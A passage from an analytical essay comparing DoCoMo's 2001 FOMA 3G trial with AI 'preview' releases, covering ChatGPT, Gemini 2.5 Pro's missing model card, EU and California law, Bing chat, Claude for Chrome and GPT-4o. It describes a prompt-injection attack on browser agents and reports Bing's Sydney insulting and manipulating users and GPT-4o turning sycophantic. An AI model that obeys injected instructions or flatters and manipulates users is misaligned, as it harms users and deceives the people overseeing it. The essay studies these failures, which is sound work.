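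FOMA also faced competition from J-Phone, a smaller Japanese carrier that was selling 2G phones with built-in cameras. Tech Monitor reported that these phones outshone FOMA, which had 134,000 subscribers at the time, against the 1.38 million DoCoMo had hoped for by March 2003. Unlike photographs, which could be sent to people who didn't own the same phone, video calls needed a videophone at both ends, and IT World Canada noted that many early buyers of the videophone were couples.

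The trial had given some warning of this in the complaint that 3G offered no new uses. But it had also drawn 147,000 applications, almost as many as the number of customers DoCoMo wanted by March 2002. That figure was misleadingly encouraging, because the applicants were asking for a free loan and many might not have been willing to pay 42,800 yen.

The trial users did resemble the first customers in one respect. DoCoMo had given 56% of the trial places to companies, and about 60% of its 3G subscribers in March 2002 were corporate.

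Subscriber growth sped up as the product improved. DoCoMo took almost 11 months to go from 100,000 to 200,000 subscribers, then added 800,000 more in less than seven months. By October 2003, one FOMA phone weighed 109 grams, compared with 150 grams for the trial videophone, and another could last about 310 hours on standby.

The slow start was a commercial disappointment, but it also limited the harm that faults could do. After six months only about one in 460 of DoCoMo's mobile customers used FOMA. High prices and patchy coverage had kept the number of users low, much as a cap would have, though DoCoMo had not intended this.

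### A network built on an early version of the standard

DoCoMo was also committed to an early version of W-CDMA, which it had chosen before the trial. W-CDMA was an international standard meant to let a customer use one phone in many countries. A standards body called 3GPP (the 3rd Generation Partnership Project) settled the first version in December 1999 and revised it about every three months. DoCoMo built its phones and network on the specifications as they stood in September 2000.

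In December 2000, 3GPP made large changes to the signals that a phone and a base station exchange to control a call. According to Nikkei Communications, a base station that supported only the new version could not connect to a phone built for the old one. DoCoMo's phones would not work on foreign networks that followed the revised standard, and visitors from those networks could not use their phones on DoCoMo's network unless the company changed its software. Tsuda admitted that the trial handsets could not roam abroad.

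J-Phone faced the same changing standard as DoCoMo. Before DoCoMo's April announcement, J-Phone's parent company postponed its full 3G launch until October 2002 to conform to the latest specifications, according to NZ Herald's *NTT DoCoMo winning race to offer first 3G mobile service*. DoCoMo responded that its own plans had not changed.

Sources differ on how far DoCoMo adapted before its October launch. Nikkei Communications reported in May 2001 that the company had decided to update the software to the latest version first, but did not report that the work was finished. *技術概要*, an overview by 尾上 and 山本 (Onoe and Yamamoto) in DoCoMo's technical journal, cited a radio specification from December 2000. DoCoMo's engineers were therefore using the revised document, but the phones in the shops may not have followed it.

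Later evidence suggests that a compatibility problem lasted for years. Techdirt's *Bridging The Gap Between DoCoMo's FOMA And W-CDMA* (2005) called the original system "pre-W-CDMA" and said DoCoMo had added proprietary enhancements to make it work. Nikkei's explanation, that DoCoMo used an early version of the common standard, is more specific and dates from the time. Both explanations could be true. Either way, DoCoMo probably made some of the changes by October 2001 but did not achieve full compatibility.

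International roaming took much longer than planned. In October 2001 DoCoMo expected to offer it in mid-2002. The first FOMA handset built for it, the N900iG, went on sale on 25 December 2004 and worked in about 115 countries and regions (NTT DoCoMo, 2004). The phone could also use GSM, the 2G system common outside Japan, so its coverage did not prove that the W-CDMA problem was over. In April 2005 DoCoMo and the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson announced that phones based on one Ericsson design had passed tests on the FOMA network. Ericsson said that a third of the world's W-CDMA phones used that design. Techdirt still expected some delay before visitors could roam smoothly in Japan.

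The early standard was only one cause of the delay. DoCoMo's foreign partners did not expect to open their own W-CDMA networks before the second half of 2002, so at first its customers had nowhere to roam. The Tokyo trial therefore could not have measured the harm from adopting the early standard, because users could not report failed connections to networks that did not exist yet. DoCoMo knew about the incompatibility only because its engineers had read the revised specification.

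Launching early also did not bring DoCoMo the global position it wanted. In the year to March 2002, it wrote down its stakes in foreign carriers by almost 1.1 trillion yen before tax. Falling telecommunications share prices caused most of that loss, so it would be unfair to attribute it to FOMA.

### The closure of FOMA in 2026

DoCoMo shut down its 3G network and i-mode on 31 March 2026 (*NTT Docomo Ends i-Mode Mobile Service That Pioneered the Emoji*). It had given more than six years' warning. The Japan Times (2019) reported in October 2019 that i-mode would end in March 2026.

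Around 350,000 individual subscribers remained on 11 March, less than three weeks before the service ended, and many were older people, according to Jiji Press' *NTT Docomo to End 3G Mobile Services at End of March* (2026). One customer in his fifties had used FOMA for more than 20 years. The Tokyo Reporter's *NTT Docomo halting 3G, bringing end to garakei flip-phone era* reported that another user, in their seventies, objected that smartphones were expensive for someone living on a pension. By contrast, the applicants for the 2001 trial were mostly young.

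Tobacco vending machines also relied on the network to check buyers' ages, and some Nissan cars relied on it for connected services. Nissan warned drivers whose cars had 3G-only adapters that they would lose these services from 1 April 2026.

Machines and company lines probably made up most of the remaining 3G contracts. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *携帯電話（3Ｇ）四半期別契約数*, a table of 3G contracts by quarter, lists 2.28 million at the end of March 2026. Japan's other two large carriers, KDDI and SoftBank, had closed their 3G networks in 2022 and 2024, so nearly all of these contracts must have been on DoCoMo's. Only about 15% belonged to individual subscribers. Tokyo had 81% of the contracts, far more than its share of the population, which would make sense if companies registered their equipment at head offices there.

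DoCoMo replaced its standard trial phones within weeks, but it needed to give years of notice before withdrawing the whole service, and some equipment still stopped working. On 2 April, ITmedia NEWS's *ドコモ、一部4G端末で通話・データ通信できず 「3G停波に伴う事象」* (2026) reported that some of DoCoMo's 4G handsets also could not make calls or use data after the 3G shutdown.

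## "Preview" and "experimental" as labels: ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro

DoCoMo called its 3G service a test when speaking to trial users and a launch when speaking to the industry, but it gave phones to only 4,500 people. OpenAI and Google have both released leading models under an experimental label without first limiting access to a small group. Anyone who opened an account could use ChatGPT in November 2022, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to everyone in March 2025, so these releases differed from ordinary launches mostly in their label.

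### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a model from its GPT-3.5 series, on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing the chatbot to "get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and that use would be free "during the research preview". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the chatbot an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

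The post acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but false answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. It also sometimes said it did not know an answer, then answered correctly when the user rephrased the question. OpenAI gave three reasons why false answers were hard to fix. During one stage of training, people rated the model's answers, but nothing checked them against the truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered. And when human trainers wrote example answers for it to imitate, they relied on their own knowledge, which could differ from what the model had learned.

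OpenAI asked users to report bad outputs through the chat interface and offered up to $500 in credits as prizes for feedback. It particularly wanted to hear about harm that might arise in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to trick the model.

The day after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman wrote that there was "a lot more demand" than expected, according to Bloomberg's *This AI Chatbot Is Blowing People’s Minds. Here’s What It’s Been Writing* (2022). *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that about a million people signed up within a week. FOMA took two years to reach a million subscribers, although its subscribers had to buy a phone first.

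With a million users, a fault that affects one person in 10,000 will affect about 100 people. A fault that affects one in a million has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. So a release on this scale can reveal very rare faults, but by then the common ones will have affected thousands of people.

The faults journalists found in the first days were common. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* reported that the chatbot occasionally produced misinformation and that users could manipulate it into giving dangerous responses. In one case it wrote a rap that ranked women and scientists of colour below white men. OpenAI had warned of false, harmful and biased output in its launch post, and it could probably have confirmed these faults with a group the size of DoCoMo's.

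The open release did give OpenAI a wider range of uses to learn from than a small group would have. It also showed the public what such a model could do, which matters if one purpose of staged release is to let society adapt.

OpenAI's launch post gave no end date for ChatGPT's research preview and no standard for ending it. In February 2023 the company began selling a $20-a-month subscription. The post is still online with its original wording, under a notice that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then". DoCoMo, by contrast, announced the last day of its trial before the trial began, so its customers could tell when the company was claiming to have a finished product.

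### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025. It was free to use, and Fortune (2025) reported that Google promoted it as its most capable model yet, leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". But Google released it without a model card or system card, the safety report that AI developers usually publish to describe how they tested a model and what risks they found.

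On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it considered the model an "experimental" release, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI and is a party to this dispute, but Google did not deny that the model card was missing.

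At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other companies pledged to publish reports on their major new models. Google also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Fortune called the missing report an apparent violation of both. It reported that Google called any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would follow when it made the final version of the model fully available.

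The first model card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome".

On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter about the delay from 60 members of the UK parliament, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. According to Fortune (2025), the letter called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It also complained that the model card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. TIME reported that the signatories wanted Google to commit to a timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models. Browne warned that if leading companies treated such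 commitments as optional, they risked a race to release ever more powerful AI without proper safeguards.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers took part in its "rigorous safety checks", including those for Gemini 2.5. But TIME confirmed that Google had not given the institute access before the release. Both statements can be true if the institute tested the model afterwards. Tests at that point can still lead to fixes but can't inform the decision to give the public access.

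Google's position is defensible because a company may change an experimental model within weeks, and a thorough report on a version about to disappear has limited use. Google had also followed the same practice before. Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025, has no entry in the list of reports on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page because, according to a footnote there, it "was released as an experimental model only".

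That precedent also shows the weakness of the policy. Google replaced Gemini 2.0 Pro while it was still experimental, so the release that would have triggered a safety report never happened. A developer could skip safety reports indefinitely by replacing one experimental model with another. The people who used Gemini 2.5 Pro for free in March were exposed to whatever risks it carried then, regardless of which version Google later declared final.

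Google could restrict access. Its developer guide from about that time stated that experimental models were "available for all users", but two new functions, speech generation and image generation, were limited to customers on an approved list. According to the guide, Google released experimental models to get feedback and to deliver updates to developers quickly, but also to "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google".

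Google's later practice undercuts its explanation. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, with a model card dated the same day. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, came out that month. Gemini 3 Pro never became a finished product. According to Google's release log, the company shut the preview down on 9 March 2026 and sent its users to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its reasoning of April 2025, Google might never have published a report on Gemini 3 Pro. The change suggests that a report at the preview stage was practical all along, although it is unclear how far the criticism prompted the change.

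### How companies use the labels in 2026

Companies can now mean different things by the same word, and Google has changed what it means by "preview". In early 2025, its guide treated experimental models as a kind of preview, "not for production use", meaning that developers should not build finished products on them. By mid-2026, Google allowed developers to use previews in production and reserved the warning for experimental models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains its two labels in *Available beta and research preview features*.

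| Company | Label | What the company tells users |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Experimental | Usually unsuitable for production, and access may change |
| Google | Preview | May be used in production, usually billed, with at least two weeks' notice of withdrawal |
| Google | Stable | Usually does not change |
| Anthropic | Research preview | At an early stage and likelier to change significantly |
| Anthropic | Beta | Further along, and stable enough for regular use |

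These definitions mostly concern reliability. They cover how soon Google may withdraw a model, but not how well it has tested the model's safeguards. The promise of notice can also be weak. Google announced the end of the Gemini 3 Pro preview on 26 February 2026, only 11 days before it shut the model down.

Users can also end up on a preview without choosing one. Google offers developers model names ending in "latest" that always point to the newest version of a type of model. In January 2026, it switched the name for its Pro models to the Gemini 3 Pro preview. Software that used that name moved to the preview automatically, though Google's policy is to warn developers by email two weeks ahead.

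Companies often label individual features and also limit who can use them. In June 2026 OpenAI released a tool for building internal websites "in preview" to certain business customers. In October it began offering a texting feature "in beta" to subscribers of its Pro plan in the United States. These limits reduce the number of people a fault can affect, but selecting users by what they pay does not select for skill at finding faults.

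When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model of 2026, on 28 October, it gave access only to selected cybersecurity defenders (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Google said it would use the time to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails. It made Carbon generally available on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*). The limited release lasted 13 days, about a tenth as long as DoCoMo's trial, but it gave Google a chance to find faults before the public had access, which the experimental label on Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

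### What a warning does to users

A label can prevent harm only by changing what people do, and experiments on similar warnings suggest that its effect depends heavily on the wording.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. A "preview" label is even further from first-person doubt, since it describes the whole product and doesn't show which answers to doubt.

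A general warning can also make people distrust correct answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. Some participants saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw uncertain passages highlighted or got advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the model. If an experimental label works the same way, it will prevent some mistakes but also cause users to reject some good answers.

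Low expectations may also make users kinder to a product. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had 260 people work with a conversational agent that was secretly a human operator, and varied only how they described the agent beforehand. Participants rated it more highly when the description suggested low competence, such as a toddler's, than when it suggested high competence. The operators performed well, so the result may reflect pleasant surprise more than patience with errors. Still, users may judge a product less harshly if it is called experimental, which gives companies a commercial reason to use the label.

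These three experiments make it plausible that a label has some effect on people who notice it, but none of them tested the words "beta" or "research preview" on a real product over weeks of use. They don't support treating the label as a substitute for a cap.

### Research and testing under the EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* (2024) has no category for previews. It exempts research, testing and development work on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", so the legal question is when a model reaches the market.

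The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time a company makes a system or general-purpose model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for unfinished products.

Guidelines from the European Commission apply this to the ways people get access to models. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples include access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Another firm, BCLP, says they also include a model built into a chatbot or a mobile app. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

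The Act has two other exceptions that a developer might try to use. One covers models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exception narrow, and a company that also sells subscriptions or wants to show off how fast it innovates would struggle to qualify.

The other exception covers temporary tests of an AI system in real-world conditions. The general exemption for research excludes these tests, but they don't count as placing a system on the market if the company meets certain conditions. The Act describes a test plan that sets the period, the place and the group of people involved, and it defines participants' informed consent. DoCoMo's trial had much the same form, with fixed dates, chosen users and questionnaires, but ChatGPT's research preview did not. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 extended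 deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley, and allowed real-world testing for more types of regulated product, according to the European Parliament.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had launched, so neither launch could have broken them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

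### How California defines "deploy"

California took a different approach with *California SB 53* (2025), which requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

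Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it, copy it, change it or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". A developer can therefore send an unreleased model to a security firm for testing without publishing a report first.

"Primary" is looser than the "sole" in the EU's research exception, since an activity can have a primary purpose and others. The definition also doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A developer might release a model mainly to learn about it, while nearly all of its users want help with their own work.

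### A worked example: the paid research preview

Suppose a company with $1 billion in annual revenue trains a new model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It calls the model a "research preview" and offers it for $20 a month to anyone in France or California. It tells subscribers that the model is unfinished and asks them to report faults.

In France the label almost certainly makes no difference. The company is supplying the model for use as part of its business, so it has placed the model on the market and the exemption for pre-market testing no longer applies. It can't rely on the research exception, because it is selling access as well as doing research. An open subscription with no test plan and no informed consent doesn't qualify as a real-world test either. Some duties would have started before the release. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations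 pose systemic risks, and their developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold.

The company has a better argument in California, though it would probably still fail. It could cite its request for feedback as proof that evaluation is the primary purpose. But subscribers are paying to use the model, and the company accepts anyone who pays, whether or not they report faults. Every large developer also learns from its users. If that were enough to qualify, the exception would cover nearly every release, and few would be subject to the reporting duty.

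If the company dropped the fee, its position in France would stay the same, and its argument in California would improve slightly. If it gave the model to 200 testers who had agreed to carry out set tasks and write up the results, the Californian exception would probably apply, more because of what the testers had agreed to do than because of their number.

Companies also label features as research previews. In January 2026 Anthropic extended its research preview of Cowork, a tool that lets Claude carry out tasks on a user's computer, to Pro subscribers. California's reporting duty applies to new or substantially modified frontier models, so a tool like this needs no new transparency report if it runs on a model that the company has already released and documented, whatever the company calls the tool. This leaves a gap, because a new tool can let an old model do things that the original tests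 didn't cover.

The two laws would also have affected the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro differently. The EU's rules require documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model, but the main document developers must publish is a summary of the training data. California's law deals directly with the complaint about Google. If it had been in force in March 2025 and the model was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

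## Small public previews that exposed faults: Bing chat and Claude for Chrome

OpenAI and Google put experimental labels on ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro but let anyone use them. Two other AI releases were closer to DoCoMo's trial with 4,500 people because they had both a label and a limit on users. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. In August 2025 Anthropic gave 1,000 subscribers a browser extension that lets Claude act on websites for them. Bing's users found its most notorious fault within days, whereas Anthropic had measured the main risk of its extension before it admitted anyone.

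### Bing chat and its waiting list

Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023, and millions of people joined the waiting list, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft pushes Bing Chat's daily turn limit to 120* (2023). The chatbot combined web search with a language model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft said it was testing the product with "a select set of people in over 169 countries". Like the applicants for DoCoMo's trial, they had volunteered to try something new.

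The testers knew they were using a preview, but for five weeks Microsoft did not confirm which model they were testing. On 15 March it announced that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest and strongest model (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

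### Hostile replies in long conversations

The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. The chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married". The newspaper put the exchange on its front page.

Other users posted screenshots of shorter quarrels. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told someone who questioned its accuracy that they had "not been a good user", according to The Jakarta Post (2023). When AFP asked the chatbot about a report that it had claimed Microsoft spied on employees, it called the story a smear campaign. Users also said it had given advice on hacking a Facebook account, which could harm people who had never used Bing.

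Microsoft said in its first-week post that the trouble arose in conversations of 15 or more questions. It gave two explanations: a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

Both explanations fit the way chatbots work. Each time the user sends a message, the program gives the model the conversation so far, and the model produces a likely continuation. After a page of argument, more argument is likely. Each hostile reply becomes part of the text the model continues, so the conversation can keep getting worse until the user starts a new one.

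In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up", and predicted that most people would never see the strange replies. The fault could be serious even if both statements were true. An overall rating is a bad way to find a fault that appears only in unusual conversations. DoCoMo's survey had a similar limitation, since most trial users were satisfied overall even though nearly half called the connections poor.

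### The cap on conversations, and how Microsoft loosened it

Microsoft had set no limit on the length of conversations at launch. On 17 February, ten days later, it set limits of five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft said that most users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. When a conversation reached the limit, the user had to start a new one, and the program cleared the earlier text.

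The cap limited the condition that triggered the fault, so Microsoft did not need to repair the model first. Because Microsoft hosted the service, it could also apply the cap to every user at once, whereas DoCoMo had needed about a month to swap 1,400 phones.

But the cap also stopped long conversations that were going well, and users complained. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, posted on 21 February, announced the first increase. The company raised the limits further over the next three months, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, recorded:

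| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

At each of these steps, the daily limit allowed ten maximum-length conversations. The limit per conversation was more relevant to the fault, and by 25 March it was above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first noticed trouble. Microsoft must have believed that its other changes had made long conversations safer. It had promised improvements to the model and a setting for more precise or more creative answers. When a conversation turned to Sydney or the chatbot's feelings, the chatbot now politely refused and ended it, which hid some of the symptoms whether or not the underlying tendency had changed.

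Microsoft was also admitting more people during the same weeks. By mid-March it had opened the chatbot to everyone, and in early May it moved to what it called an open preview. Relaxing two limits at about the same time makes the results harder to interpret. If hostile replies had become more common in late March, Microsoft would have had to work out whether longer conversations or different users were responsible.

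In May, Microsoft (2023) called the preview critical to offering the chatbot to more users. The preview did lead to a quick correction, but it is less clear that Microsoft needed a public preview to find this fault.

### An earlier warning from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". In its February post, the company claimed only that internal testing would not typically turn up such long conversations. This weaker claim is plausible, because an employee checking search results has little reason to argue with a chatbot for two hours. But Microsoft could have asked some testers to do that. And if 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages, Microsoft could have seen a few of them without millions of users.

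Microsoft had already tested a chatbot called Sydney outside the laboratory. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude. According to the post, when the user threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, noted that Fortune could not confirm the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled the ones that became famous three months later. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another reply from the thread: "I do not need or want your feedback."

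When a user complained about Sydney, a Microsoft customer service representative asked whether the complaint was even about Bing, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. In February, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

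A Microsoft spokesperson said the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models, and that what it learned there had informed the new Bing. That may be true of other faults, but Microsoft did not cap conversations until almost three months after the forum complaint about this one. The cap came only ten days after the February launch. Publicity made the difference, because journalists could try the February version and millions of people knew about it, whereas Microsoft had not initially disclosed the test in India.

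The test also bypassed a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to assess new models for major risks before the public could use them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose in 2024 that Microsoft had tried an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of this through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

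Microsoft first denied using any OpenAI model in the Indian tests, but confirmed Kokotajlo's account after Roose's article was published. The copy in NZ Herald still contains only the denial. Microsoft's spokesman said that Bing had run "a small flight", or limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, according to the updated article in The New York Times (2024). The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. An independent member of OpenAI's own board of directors learned about the trial only from an employee, after a board meeting, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

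Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), asked OpenAI whether it had since changed its review process and for a list of every time a product had bypassed that process.

It is unclear whether the early GPT-4 or an older model wrote the replies in the November complaint. Either way, users in Microsoft's trial found the fault but had no reliable way to report it to the engineers. DoCoMo made its participants answer questionnaires, published the results and delayed the videophones when it found a bug. Microsoft left complaints from its trial in India on a forum where the person answering did not know which product they were about. A small trial run this way has most of the drawbacks of an early release, since real people encounter the faults, but little of the benefit.

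Microsoft can argue that it prepared for the release. Microsoft (2023) wrote in April that it had worked to identify, measure and reduce potential harms beforehand, and its president, Brad Smith, described teams that built new measurements for the purpose. The company had also withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 because it produced racist messages. So Microsoft knew that users would provoke a chatbot, which makes the missed complaints harder to excuse.

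### Browser agents and prompt injection

A chatbot like the 2023 version of Bing mostly produces text, and the user decides what to do with it. A browser agent also carries out tasks the user gives it, such as arranging a meeting, by reading web pages, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Because it works in the user's own browser, it can often use accounts the user is already logged in to.

This makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling it to forward a private document to a stranger. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's line as text, and may treat both as instructions. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the user's computer. The line can also be invisible to a person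 but readable to the model, as BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* explained.

Ordinary security measures help only partly, because the agent has to read untrusted pages to be useful. Anthropic describes every web page an agent visits as a possible route for an attack.

### The pilot with 1,000 users

Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome on 26 August 2025. It gave access to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month, and let others join a waiting list. The company described the release as a controlled pilot that would help it develop better security practices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025).

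Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic published a measurement of the main fault on the day it opened the pilot. It had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome* reported that 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of browser-specific attacks, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero, according to *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*.

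The safeguards included classifiers, programs that look for suspicious content or behaviour. Anthropic also blocked sites with financial services, adult content or pirated material by default, and Claude asked for permission before risky actions such as sharing personal data. Blocking a category limits the damage even when an attack gets through. For example, an attacker can't make the agent transfer money through a bank's website if the agent can't open it. But the blocked categories did not include email, where a successful attack could expose years of private messages.

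An 11.2% attack success rate is high for a security measure. If each attack independently had that chance of succeeding, a user who encountered ten would have about a 70% chance of falling victim to at least one. The zero success rate for browser-specific attacks may not hold for attacks that outsiders devise, because Anthropic chose the attacks it tested and could design its defences with them in mind.

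Anthropic could estimate the success rate of its attacks by repeating them in a laboratory. The pilot with 1,000 subscribers was more useful for learning which sites people visited, which permissions they granted and what attacks looked like in practice. But criminals have little reason to design an attack for 1,000 people scattered across the web, so a pilot with few attacks would be poor evidence of what they would do once millions used the tool.

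### From research preview to beta

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and offered it to everyone on the Max plan. It said Claude's improved resistance to prompt injection had informed the decision. It reported that an automated attacker that adapted its attempts had a success rate of about 1% against Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, and acknowledged that this was still a meaningful risk. In December it extended the beta to all its paid plans.

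The fall from 11.2% to 1% is encouraging, but the figures come from different tests, so their ratio is not a reliable measure of progress. Total harm can also rise while the attack success rate falls. Suppose each user meets one attack. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2%, about 112 attacks succeed. With 100,000 users and a rate of 1%, about 1,000 do. A company deciding whether to widen access needs to consider both the success rate and the number of people exposed.

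### Finding a fault before or after admitting users

Anthropic's order of events was better for users. Those who read the announcement knew the specific danger and could keep the agent away from sensitive accounts. Bing's early users knew only that a preview might behave unexpectedly, which gave them little idea what to do.

The two faults also required different methods of detection. Users notice when a chatbot insults them and can take a screenshot, so Microsoft could learn a lot from complaints once it paid attention to them. But a successful prompt injection may leave no sign that the user would recognise, so if Anthropic had relied on user reports, it might have heard about only the clumsiest attacks.

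The consequences also differ. Microsoft could end a hostile conversation by clearing it, although it couldn't undo the distress or embarrassment. Anthropic can switch off its extension but can't retrieve a document that the agent has already sent to a thief. That is a good reason to measure the risk before release, and to doubt whether an 11.2% attack success rate was low enough to begin the preview. The risk also extended to friends and colleagues whose messages were in the 1,000 subscribers' inboxes, though only the subscribers had accepted it.

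Neither company announced in advance what result would justify the next stage. Microsoft said it would bring back longer conversations "responsibly" and announced new limits as it went, but it did not give a maximum rate of hostile replies. Anthropic promised to expand access gradually as safety improved, and later cited measured progress as a reason for expanding, which is closer to a criterion. But it did not say beforehand what attack success rate it would accept, or on which test. DoCoMo had not set a required connection rate either, only a date. If Anthropic had published a target before the pilot, such as a maximum success rate for attacks written by outsiders, users could have judged whether it widened access because the tool had met the target or because the company was ready to sell it more widely.

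## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users. Unlike Bing's users, who complained about its hostile replies, this group liked the fault, and their approval was the main reason OpenAI went ahead with the release.

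### What changed in training

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. The company updated it several times, each time with further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one stage of that training. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

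For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

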